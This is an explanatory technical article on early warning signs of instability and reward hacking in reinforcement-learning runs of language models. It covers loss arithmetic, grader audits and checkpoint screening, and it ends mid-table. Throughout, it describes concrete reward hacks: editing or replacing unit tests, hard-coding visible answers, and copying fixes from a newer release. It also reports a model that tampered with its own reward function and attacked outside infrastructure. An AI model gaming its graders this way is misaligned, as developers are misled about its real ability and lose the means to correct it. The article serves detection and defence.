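# Early warning signs of reward hacking and instability in long reinforcement-learning runs of language models

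## How a reinforcement-learning run works, and why its loss curve says little

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked examples. A language model writes a response, a procedure scores it, and an optimiser changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers apply the method to language models already pretrained on large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a program, such as a checker for the final answer to a mathematics problem or a set of unit tests for code.

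A run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Over a long run, the optimisation can become unstable and degrade the model's outputs, or the model can learn to score well without doing the task. Engineers want to catch either failure early, while they still have a healthy checkpoint to return to. People from other kinds of machine learning tend to look first at the training loss, but it is nearly useless here because of the arithmetic of a single training step.

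### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each step begins with a batch of prompts. An inference engine, the *sampler*, loads the policy's current weights and generates one or more responses to each prompt. Each response is a *rollout*; for an agent that works over many turns, a rollout is one full episode. The reward model or checker scores every rollout. A separate program, the *trainer*, then computes gradients on the rollouts and updates the weights, and the sampler loads the new weights for the next step. With the same weights, the sampler and trainer should assign the same probability to a given token, but in practice the probabilities differ slightly, which is called *sampler-trainer mismatch*.

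A raw score is a poor guide for updating the model. If every response to an easy prompt earns 1, that score gives no reason to prefer any of them. The trainer therefore uses the *advantage*, which is how much better a rollout or token did than expected. It calculates this by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on policy optimisation, proves that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the situation before the action leaves the gradient unchanged on average, while a well-chosen one makes it less noisy.

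The two standard algorithms for language models differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model, the *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic, often as large as the policy, takes a partial response and predicts the reward to expect, which is called a *value prediction*. A formula called generalised advantage estimation turns rewards and value predictions into one advantage per token. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* lists the order of work in one step: generate, score, predict values, compute token probabilities, estimate advantages, update the critic, update the policy. The trainer can repeat the two updates on the same rollouts, and NVIDIA's example configuration does so four times.

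Repetition creates a complication, because after one update the policy is no longer the one that generated the data. PPO corrects for this with the *importance ratio*,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy during the update and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to maximise

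$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right],$$

with $A_t$ the advantage and $\varepsilon$ a small number such as 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, pushing the ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ brings no further gain; for a token with a negative advantage, the same holds below $1-\varepsilon$. The minimum keeps the full penalty wherever a change has made matters worse. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39, because in one task it ended up far below the random policy. Those policies were tiny networks, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, though the danger of oversized updates does.

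Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. The sampler generates $G$ rollouts for each prompt, and these form a *group*. With $r_i$ as the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the rollout receives the same value. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped expression. If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, the group has no variance and every advantage in it is zero; this is a *zero-variance group*, and it contributes nothing to learning.

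Either algorithm can also penalize the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy, usually from the start of the run. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the *KL to reference*, which measures how far the policy's token distribution has moved from the reference model's, in units called nats. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$. Hugging Face's open-source trainer, documented in *GRPO Trainer*, sets $\beta$ to 0 by default, in which case it doesn't log the KL.

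### What the loss works out to

Optimisation software minimises, so the trainer flips the sign of the objective and logs the result as the loss. At the first update on a batch, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same policy, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* of his course on training language models after pretraining that this holds for the whole run if the trainer makes a single pass over each batch without splitting it. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, and Hugging Face's trainer does so by default.

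With all ratios at 1 and no KL term, the loss reduces to

$$L = -\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\, A_i ,$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the weight of token $t$ in rollout $i$. The loss is minus the weighted mean advantage. But the trainer has just subtracted the mean reward from every reward, so the advantages in a group sum to zero by construction. The gradient does not vanish with them. It equals $-\sum w_{i,t} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$, and since each advantage multiplies a different direction in weight space, the terms do not generally cancel.

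Take a prompt with four rollouts of equal length and rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1 and the loss is 0. It is 0 at step 1, and a group with the same rewards gives 0 again at step 1,000. Suppose the policy has improved by then and gets three of the four right. The advantages become +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, and the loss is still 0. If it gets all four right, the loss is 0 once more, only now the gradient is zero too and the group teaches the policy nothing. (Some code divides by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation, which turns the ±1 of the first case into ±0.87 and changes nothing else.)

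A nonzero logged loss may come from differences in response length. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over rollouts, which keeps the loss in our example at 0 whatever the lengths. Many later implementations use a token mean, which weights every token in the batch equally. If the two correct answers are 100 tokens each and the two wrong ones are 300, the weighted mean advantage is (200 − 600)/800 = −0.5, and the loss is +0.5. Swapping the lengths changes the loss to −0.5, with the same accuracy, rewards and advantages. A third convention divides each rollout's token sum by a constant, such as the maximum response length, before averaging over rollouts. With a constant of 1,000, the original lengths give a loss of +0.1. So a token-mean loss that drifts downward over several hundred steps may reflect only that correct answers have grown longer relative to wrong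 ones.

Adding a KL term does little to make the loss more informative. At ratio 1, and with advantages that cancel, the loss equals $\beta$ times the KL to reference, which starts at zero and rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, as it must to learn anything. A user's run in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* fits this derivation well. The logged loss was 0 for many steps, while the gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12. Another forum member, not one of the developers, multiplied the final KL of 0.00055 by the coefficient 0.04 and got within two per cent of the final reported loss of 0.0000217.

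Repeated updates on one batch let the ratios move, and the loss then falls within the batch. In the example with equal lengths and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it can fall no lower than −0.2, because clipping caps the gain on each token. The next batch starts again near 0. The depth of each dip reflects how far the policy moved on that batch, not whether the move helped. The loss has no upper limit, because a token with a negative advantage whose probability grows incurs the full unclipped penalty. A sudden large spike or a loss of "not a number" (NaN) is therefore worth investigating. Lambert's table of healthy and unhealthy readings, which he labels illustrative, lists a "decreasing" policy loss as healthy and a "diverging or NaN" one as unhealthy, but only the unhealthy reading follows from the objective.

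PPO with a critic gives much the same result. Trainers commonly shift the advantages in a batch to a mean of zero, so the policy term again averages to zero when the ratio is 1. Many also add the critic's squared prediction error to the total loss. The loss curve then mostly tracks the critic, and it can fall because the critic predicts rewards better, even while the policy stays the same or gets worse.

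In supervised learning, the dataset stays fixed while the weights change, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts that dataset, so a falling training loss means a better fit. OpenAI's chapter describes two differences in policy optimisation. The data come from the policy itself and change with every update, and the "loss" does not approximate performance, even on average. It is useful only because its gradient at the current weights points in the right direction. The chapter says that "the loss function means nothing", because an optimiser can steadily lower the loss on one batch while the policy's performance collapses.

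### Three failures

An engineer who gives up on the loss needs other instruments, and which ones depends on what has gone wrong.

In unstable optimisation, the rewards and advantages are correct, but the updates move the policy too far or in directions that the data do not support, as happened with the robotics policy without clipping. In language models, the damage tends to appear in token probabilities, gradients and response length. Hugging Face's *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (April 2025) reported that plain GRPO with default settings was unstable and that response lengths rose sharply midway through training. The team suspected that responses cut off at the length limit had destabilised the run, and found that replacing the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps controlled the problem.

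*Advantage corruption* means that advantages have the wrong sign, the wrong size or no information in them. Even an optimiser that works correctly can then push the policy the wrong way. For example, if a critic overrates a promising partial answer, a correct continuation can fall short of the prediction and get a negative advantage. The clearest symptom is an *out-of-range value*, a value prediction higher or lower than any possible future reward, such as 1.4 when rewards run from 0 to 1. Ordinary bugs can also corrupt advantages. Lambert lists code that attaches the reward to the last position of a padded array instead of the last token the policy generated, and division by zero in zero-variance groups. He calls such bugs silent because training continues while the model learns the wrong thing.

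Unlike instability, *reward hacking* occurs while training works as designed. Training maximises a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the true one. For example, a coding agent might edit the unit tests so that they pass. The checker then returns 1, the advantage is positive, and the update makes test-editing more likely, as the objective requires. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to compression. An evaluator maps many different behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. They cite a formal definition that requires the true reward to fall. The looser definition above is more useful for monitoring, because a policy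 that gains proxy reward without improving in real ability is already a problem.

Unstable optimisation, advantage corruption and reward hacking require different measurements. Unstable optimisation shows up in token probabilities and gradients, and advantage corruption shows up in the rewards, value predictions and advantages. Reward hacking may not disturb any of these, so finding it requires some judgement of the rollouts that does not depend on the proxy. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses "objective-level hacking" for a bias that enters the objective when individual tokens get the wrong weight. The paper contrasts this with reward hacking, which exploits a faulty verifier. Despite its name, objective-level hacking belongs with unstable optimisation.

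These categories overlap in practice. A jump in response length may come from instability or from a reward model that scores long answers higher, and a critic that fails badly enough will also destabilise the optimisation.

### Why length makes each failure likelier

Each step's data come from the policy that the previous step produced, so a small error can grow over later steps. No fixed dataset keeps the policy from drifting, and when $\beta$ is 0, the reference model doesn't either. Dong and colleagues report an example in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The mismatch between sampler and trainer kept growing over the run, although both received the same weights at every step. The researchers argue that such growth must come from a persistent bias in the objective rather than temporary noise. In their experiments,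 correcting for the bias slowed the growth markedly.

Group-relative advantages carry less information as the policy improves, because when every rollout in a group succeeds, all their advantages are zero. When half of all rollouts succeed, a group of 16 is almost never all correct, but at a success rate of 95 per cent, about 44 per cent of groups are ($0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$). A critic has to keep updating its value estimates as the policy changes.

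Reward hacking needs optimisation pressure and opportunities, and a long run supplies both. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward goes together with real quality early in training. Further optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. *DeepSeekMath* had similarly warned that an old reward model may not be enough to supervise a policy that has since changed, and the iterative variant of its method keeps retraining the reward model on fresh rollouts.

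Longer runs give the policy more chances to find an exploit. Dong and colleagues sampled 128 problems per step with 16 responses each, or 2,048 rollouts. An exploit that the policy stumbles on once in 100,000 rollouts would turn up about every 49 steps. A pilot run of 20 steps would miss it about two times in three, while a run of 1,000 steps would produce it about 20 times even if training never reinforced it. GRPO would reinforce it most strongly on hard prompts, where honest attempts fail, because a single success in a group of 16 rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group.

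### Why the reward curve does not fill the gap

OpenAI's chapter advises readers to ignore the loss and watch only average return, the total reward per episode. This is sound advice when the return measures exactly what one wants, as in most teaching examples. But a language model's training reward is a proxy, and under reward hacking it rises because the model is exploiting the proxy's flaws. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a book chapter for practitioners, warns that average reward can also rise while a model is becoming unstable. It recommends tracking reward alongside accuracy on separate evaluation problems, response length, entropy and advantage statistics.

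The reward curve is slow to show instability. The policy's token probabilities can shift a good deal before enough final answers change to move the average reward, and a small decline is then hard to distinguish from noise. If success rates differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the random draw of 128 prompts alone gives the mean reward a standard error of about 0.035. A true drop of three percentage points would therefore be indistinguishable from noise in any single step.

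*Drift* is sustained movement of the policy or its training signals away from their healthy state, before performance visibly fails. *Collapse* is a lasting loss of performance or of learning signal from which the run does not recover by itself. A failure's *onset* is the first training step at which it meets a stated definition, and *lead time* is the number of steps between an alarm and the onset. Dong and colleagues report that declines in performance often come with abnormal gradient norms and abnormal entropy (the spread of the policy's next-token distribution, near zero when the output is almost deterministic). A signal that changes only once performance declines can confirm the decline but gives no lead time.

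The table lists the candidate signals, with the data that each requires and the failure on which it mainly bears.

| Signal | Data it requires | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range values | Value predictions and the possible range of future reward | Advantage corruption |
| Share of zero-variance groups | Rewards within each group | Advantage corruption |
| KL to reference | Token probabilities under the policy and the reference model | Unstable optimisation, reward hacking |
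| Sampler-trainer mismatch | Probabilities of the same tokens in sampler and trainer, with the same weights | Unstable optimisation |
| Entropy | The policy's next-token distributions | Unstable optimisation |
| Gradient norm | The gradient of each update | Unstable optimisation |
| Share of clipped tokens | Importance ratios and the sign of the advantages | Unstable optimisation |
| Response length and truncation | Token counts of the rollouts | Unstable optimisation, reward hacking |
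| Gap between proxy reward and independent scores | Training rewards, separate evaluations, a reading of sample rollouts | Reward hacking |
| Internal signals | The model's activations and gradients on particular rollouts | Reward hacking |

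## What to check before the run starts

An engineer can test much of the system before the first update, because the starting checkpoint (the policy's weights before any reinforcement learning) can already generate rollouts for the graders to score. The audit of environments and graders comes first, since a faulty grader spoils every measurement that relies on it. The engineer then measures how often the starting model hacks, checks whether the checkpoint is fit for training, and stores baselines.

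### Auditing the environments and graders

An *environment* is a task together with its files, its tools and the grader that scores the result. By spring 2026, Anthropic was automatically reviewing all its environments before and during training runs. But according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), a person had to rule on every flag, and new flaws arrived faster than staff could fix them. Staff also found that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which may teach a model to hide how it really reasons. In April, two months after reward hacking had led it to roll back three days of another run, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software beneath them, imposed a common specification on rewards and environments, and required each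 repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could enter another run.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix, a high share for a mix already under automated review. The figure combines reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and the post gives neither a breakdown nor a total, so it doesn't show how many environments a model could hack. Anthropic also acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which kept flawed ones in training too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. A smaller team could log the reason for every dismissal and have a second person recheck a sample.

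A missed flaw can lead to dangerous behavior as well as wasted training steps. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated scenarios, the model then attacked outside infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function, while the same model before this training did nothing comparable. Flawed environments are far less concentrated in any normal training mix.

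Anthropic says little about how its reviewers test an environment. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models trained mostly on coding tasks, describes a procedure in enough detail to copy. It begins with the reference patch, a known correct solution. The tests that the patch should fix must fail before it and pass after it, all other tests must pass both times, and the results must hold across eight reruns. (Eight reruns catch gross flakiness only. A test that fails at random one time in twenty gets through all eight about two times in three.)

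Next, a coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent receives the task, the tests, the reference patch and the full record of all four attempts. It first writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt against those requirements before comparing its verdict with the reward. A wrong solution that passed suggests weak tests, while a correct one that failed suggests overly strict tests or a broken environment.

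Xiaomi's team also removed build logs, caches, later commits in the project's history and network access, because these could leak the answer. In early experiments the model had learned to install a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair and copy the fix. A "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. It found many that the team had never seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more, until the agent could find none. In the final runs the share of rollouts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2 per cent, although 2 per cent of the 25,000 rollouts in each step would still be 500. The low rate can't be attributed to the audit alone, because the grader also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero during training.

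A hack agent may find nothing because it is weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports attacks on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An exploit had to pass the task's tests and behave differently from the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 tasks (22.4 per cent). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, found them for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs. Different behaviour is not always wrong, and on a stricter count, which requires the difference to appear on an input that the bug report describes, the rates were 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5. The tasks come from only two projects, so neither rate transfers to another training set, but the gap between attackers probably does. The attacker should be at least as capable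 as the team expects the policy to become.

Claimed exploits and claimed repairs should both be checked by running the code. When Rajan withheld the reference patch from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of the model's 91 passing "exploits" were actually correct fixes. Counting them as exploits would have wrongly marked sound tasks as hackable. Of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits, 61.9 per cent failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected correct solutions. A model acting as judge classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one of those repairs.

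Graders that reject correct work are easy to overlook because the task just looks hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes language-model judges that examine groups of rollouts with no successes and decide whether the cause is real difficulty, an underspecified task, a broken environment or a grading failure. Beam's developers used these judges for ongoing diagnosis, but they would work equally well on rollouts from the starting checkpoint. Tasks whose graders reject correct work also encourage hacking, since only a hack can earn a reward on them. Anthropic lists environments that are impossible to solve without cheating among the largest contributors to misaligned behaviour.

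*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a report on training across 147 environments, lists known weaknesses that include leaked references, solutions recoverable from the environment, lookup tables and "constant-answer floors". A quick test for the last is to submit the same answer to every task and check the score.

### How often the starting model already hacks

To measure the initial hacking rate, the engineer samples each prompt many times at the training temperature, classifies every rollout and records the share of hacks for each prompt. Detecting rare hacks requires large samples. If a behaviour occurs in 0.16 per cent of rollouts, there is about a two in three chance that it will not appear in 256 samples, and about a one in five chance that it will not appear in 1,024.

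Hacks that rare can still take over a run. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
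| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent and was still climbing when its run ended at step 100. Li concludes that the initial rate affects how fast a hack spreads and that no rate is low enough to be safe. The order in the table is clear, but the lowest shares are uncertain. All six shares are whole multiples of 1/640, so the initial share for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story.

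Other experiments in the same post show that the initial rate is not the only factor. Li rewarded the word "silver" alongside a set of visible writing rules and changed only how the rules counted towards the score. When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in more than half of the responses after 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, which the model satisfied from the start, this took 47 steps. When seven rules counted on average, leaving room for steady improvement, it took 77. Li's explanation is that when rollouts don't differ in legitimate reward, the hidden reward determines the direction of the update. A rule forbidding the letter v encouraged the hack, even though "silver" breaks that rule, because it made the legitimate task harder. A team that tightens a grader should therefore measure again how often the starting model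 can solve the task.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of hacking before the run starts. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. They recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each environment contains one of two planted loopholes. In one, the prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function, so the model can write its own lenient version. In the other, the prompt asks for minimal code that passes the visible examples, which encourages the model to hard-code their answers.

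A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times when the order of prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate changed. Deng and colleagues conclude that the initial rate alone does not determine onset. This conflicts less with Li's table than it seems to, because Li varied the hack while keeping the model, prompt and training settings fixed, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different policies and settings. A baseline rate can help rank the hacks within one planned run, but it can't show which of two planned runs will go wrong first.

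Their simulator replaces the language model with a table of probabilities and works as follows.

1. Each prompt gets three probabilities, for a correct rollout, a hack, and anything else. Rollouts from the starting model set their initial values.
2. At each simulated step, the planned training settings determine which prompts come up and how many rollouts each one gets. The simulator draws that many outcomes at random from the prompt's probabilities.
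3. It turns the rewards of these outcomes into advantages within each group, as GRPO would.
4. It updates the probabilities of all prompts, including those outside the batch, and returns to step 2.

In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the table of probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of drawn outcomes and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that a prompt already has. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, and through it a hack that pays on one problem can spread to others. (The actual code applies the update to log-odds instead of probabilities and smooths it over steps.) To obtain $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Deng and colleagues fit them to *reference runs*, a few cheaper real runs in which they observed the mix of outcomes at every step. The simulator can then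 play through settings that nobody has run, and repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onsets.

For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, used it to predict onset in eight training set-ups for the larger one, and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each set-up. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed medians was 0.85. A baseline that used five real runs of each set-up to predict the other five had an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67. The baseline did worse mainly because onset varies so much between runs that differ only in their random seed. For early onsets (the 20th percentile), which matter more to someone choosing a safe run length, the simulator was only slightly better, with a loss of 7.9 per cent against 8.3. One set-up, with a lower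 learning rate, shows zero error for both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the evaluation then counts the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the average errors for the median are 12.9 per cent for the simulator and 26.9 per cent for the baseline.

The simulator was most useful for choosing the order of prompts. In real training, four orders the researchers selected with its help delayed onset by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four ordinary ones. Easy-first ordering, a common choice, led to earlier onset than many alternatives. Using more rollouts per prompt could also make onset earlier.

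The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. Measuring the starting probabilities adds to that. For the first loophole, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems. That is about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates at the default batch size. They don't report the GPU-hours for this sampling.

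The evidence covers only two planted loopholes, small models, and hacks that a detector with access to hidden tests can recognise. The reference runs must use the same pool of prompts as the planned run. If the detector didn't recognise an exploit, those rollouts would be counted as correct or "other", and the simulator would never predict the exploit's rise. Half of all rollouts is also a late threshold for declaring a problem. The simulator might be worth building for a team that runs many variants on one set of prompts, but for a single large run, the findings on prompt order and group size are more useful than the forecast.

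### Screening the starting checkpoint

Reinforcement learning usually follows *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest score, which teams tend to start from, can be the worst choice. Aphale and Liu (2026) report such a case in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, saved five checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data, and trained each for 400 steps with GRPO, repeating everything with three random seeds. More fine-tuning raised pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, from 0.151 to 0.187. But the best pass@10 during GRPO (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) fell from 0.806 to 0.481, and the entropy of the starting checkpoints fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats.

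Their explanation runs through zero-variance groups. With binary rewards, success probability $p$ and group size $g$, all rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability

$$(1-p)^g + p^g.$$

More than half of groups carry no gradient once $p$ drops below 0.159 for groups of 4, 0.083 for groups of 8, 0.042 for 16 and 0.021 for 32. The most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint started at 0.187 in groups of 8, well above the threshold. By step 200 it had fallen to 0.020, a rate at which about 85 per cent of groups carry no gradient. The thresholds follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any model, provided that $p$ is the success rate on an individual prompt. An average of 0.2 can hide many prompts at zero, so it is better to check the rate for each prompt. To build their training set, Aphale and Liu sampled each problem 16 times and kept those with 1 to 14 successes. Anyone who copies this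 filter should read some of the passing rollouts on the hardest problems, because a hack also counts as a success.

The entropy screen needs only one forward pass per prompt to get the distribution over the first token of the response. It then averages the entropy of that distribution over 40 problems. Aphale and Liu flag a checkpoint as risky if the average is below 0.18 nats. Across 15 observations (five checkpoints with three seeds each), the rank correlation between starting entropy and the best later pass@10 was +0.69. The correlation for starting pass@1 was −0.75, which is slightly stronger and in the opposite direction from what the usual rule assumes.

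All 15 observations come from one model, and Aphale and Liu chose the threshold on the same data. In the seed they used for calibration, the threshold did not flag a checkpoint with 0.192 nats that finished second worst. It did flag the checkpoint with 1.9 passes, which they recommend and which had the highest pass@10 in their larger final evaluation. On a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, no checkpoint's average fell below 0.18 and none got worse under GRPO. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't show whether the threshold would catch a checkpoint that does get worse.

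High entropy does not guarantee a good pass@10 either. When Aphale and Liu raised entropy with label smoothing, which trains the model to spread a little probability over the whole vocabulary, the best pass@10 dropped to 0.214, the lowest in the study. They argue that smoothing moves probability away from correct continuations, but this is hard to reconcile with the checkpoint's pass@1 of 0.600, the highest they measured.

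In their conference slides, Aphale and Liu advise rejecting any checkpoint with entropy below 0.18 nats, but in their paper they call low entropy a "cautionary triage signal". The evidence supports only the paper's weaker claim. If two checkpoints of the same base model have similar scores, the one with higher entropy is probably the better choice, but the evidence doesn't justify 0.18 nats as a general cutoff.

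### Recording the baselines

Most later alarms depend on comparing the run with its starting state, and that comparison is unreliable once the settings, graders or detectors have changed. The readings below all come from the starting checkpoint.

| Baseline | How to record it | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | pass@1 and pass@10 on fixed held-out problems, at the training temperature | Change in real ability |
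| Proxy reward | Mean and spread per environment, with the lowest and highest possible reward | Reward curve, out-of-range values |
| Independent score | A judge or stricter tests on the same rollouts | Gap between proxy and true reward |
| Hacking rate | Share per prompt and type of hack, with the detector's version | Spread of known hacks |
| Zero-variance groups | Share at the planned group size, split into all-fail and all-pass | Loss of learning signal |
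| Entropy | Mean over fixed prompts and token positions | Narrowing of the policy |
| Response length | Median, longest tenth, share cut off at the limit | Length drift |
| Reference probabilities | The reference model's token probabilities on stored responses | KL to reference |
| Step-zero probability comparison | The same tokens in sampler and trainer | Sampler-trainer mismatch |
| Gradient norm | Several batches, without applying the update | Abnormal updates |

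It helps to store the rollouts as well as the metrics. If the team improves its hack detector at step 600, it can rescore the original rollouts and learn whether a higher hacking rate comes from the policy or from the detector. The team should also record the versions of environments and graders, since fixing one mid-run can change the reward even if the policy stays the same. Measuring everything twice with different random seeds gives a first estimate of the noise, which the team needs in order to interpret later changes.

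Each metric also has to keep the same definition before and during the run. Aphale and Liu's probe before training averages entropy over 40 problems, while the one during training takes the lowest value among five. For their least fine-tuned checkpoint, the first probe gives 0.227 nats and the second gives 0.078 at step 10. Plotting both values on one curve would show entropy falling by two-thirds in ten steps, but the change in definition could account for the whole drop.

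## Checking the advantages: impossible values and groups without signal

Advantages determine which tokens a run reinforces, and the trainer already has all the numbers needed to check them. The possible failures depend on where the baseline comes from. A critic can predict a reward that no response could earn, which may make a correct token's advantage negative. Training without a critic avoids this failure, but the model then learns only from reward differences within a group, which can vanish or shrink to noise.

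### From value predictions to advantages

Generalised advantage estimation starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each token. Let $r_t$ be the reward at token $t$, $V(s_t)$ the prediction just before that token, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, which most language-model trainers leave at 1. The one-step error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the value after the last token is zero. The advantage adds up this error and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

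$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}.$$

With the second form, the trainer can compute advantages backwards from the last token. The setting $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, with no discount and a single final reward $R$, the intermediate predictions cancel and $A_t = R - V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, every token except the last gets its advantage from the critic alone. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) deliberately uses this setting, while NVIDIA's example uses 0.95. A lower $\lambda$ makes the advantages less noisy but passes on more of the critic's errors.

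The same formula gives the critic's training target, $A_t + V(s_t)$. At $\lambda = 1$, this target is $R$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the target includes the critic's own earlier predictions, which is called bootstrapping.

### The range check

The true value of a partial response is the average reward over all the ways the policy might continue it. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. So if the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, with no discount, every true value lies between 0 and 1, and a prediction of 1.3 must be wrong. Checking for such predictions doesn't require labels or a second model.

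The engineer does have to work out the right range, because common settings move it. Many PPO trainers charge the KL penalty as a small negative reward at every token. Expected future penalties can only reduce the total, so the ceiling stays at 1 while the floor drops below 0. With $\beta = 0.05$, 1,000 tokens still to come and 0.01 nats per token, it drops to −0.5. KL has no upper limit, so the floor has to come from the penalties in recent rollouts. (Some trainers estimate the KL from the sampled token alone, and this estimate can be negative. A single rollout can then total more than 1, but the true average can't.)

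Reward scaling changes the range of possible values. NVIDIA's example maps rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which makes a prediction of −0.6 valid. A length penalty also makes the range depend on the position in the response. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a penalty grows evenly from 0 to 1 over the last 2,048 tokens before the length limit. A response halfway through those tokens can earn at most 0.5, so 0.8 is an impossible value there, although it would pass a check against a fixed maximum of 1.

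A four-token answer shows the damage. The answer is correct and earns 1, but the critic's predictions climb past the ceiling.

| Token | Value prediction | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Critic's target, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.43 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.10 | +0.13 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −0.30 | −0.28 | 1.02 |
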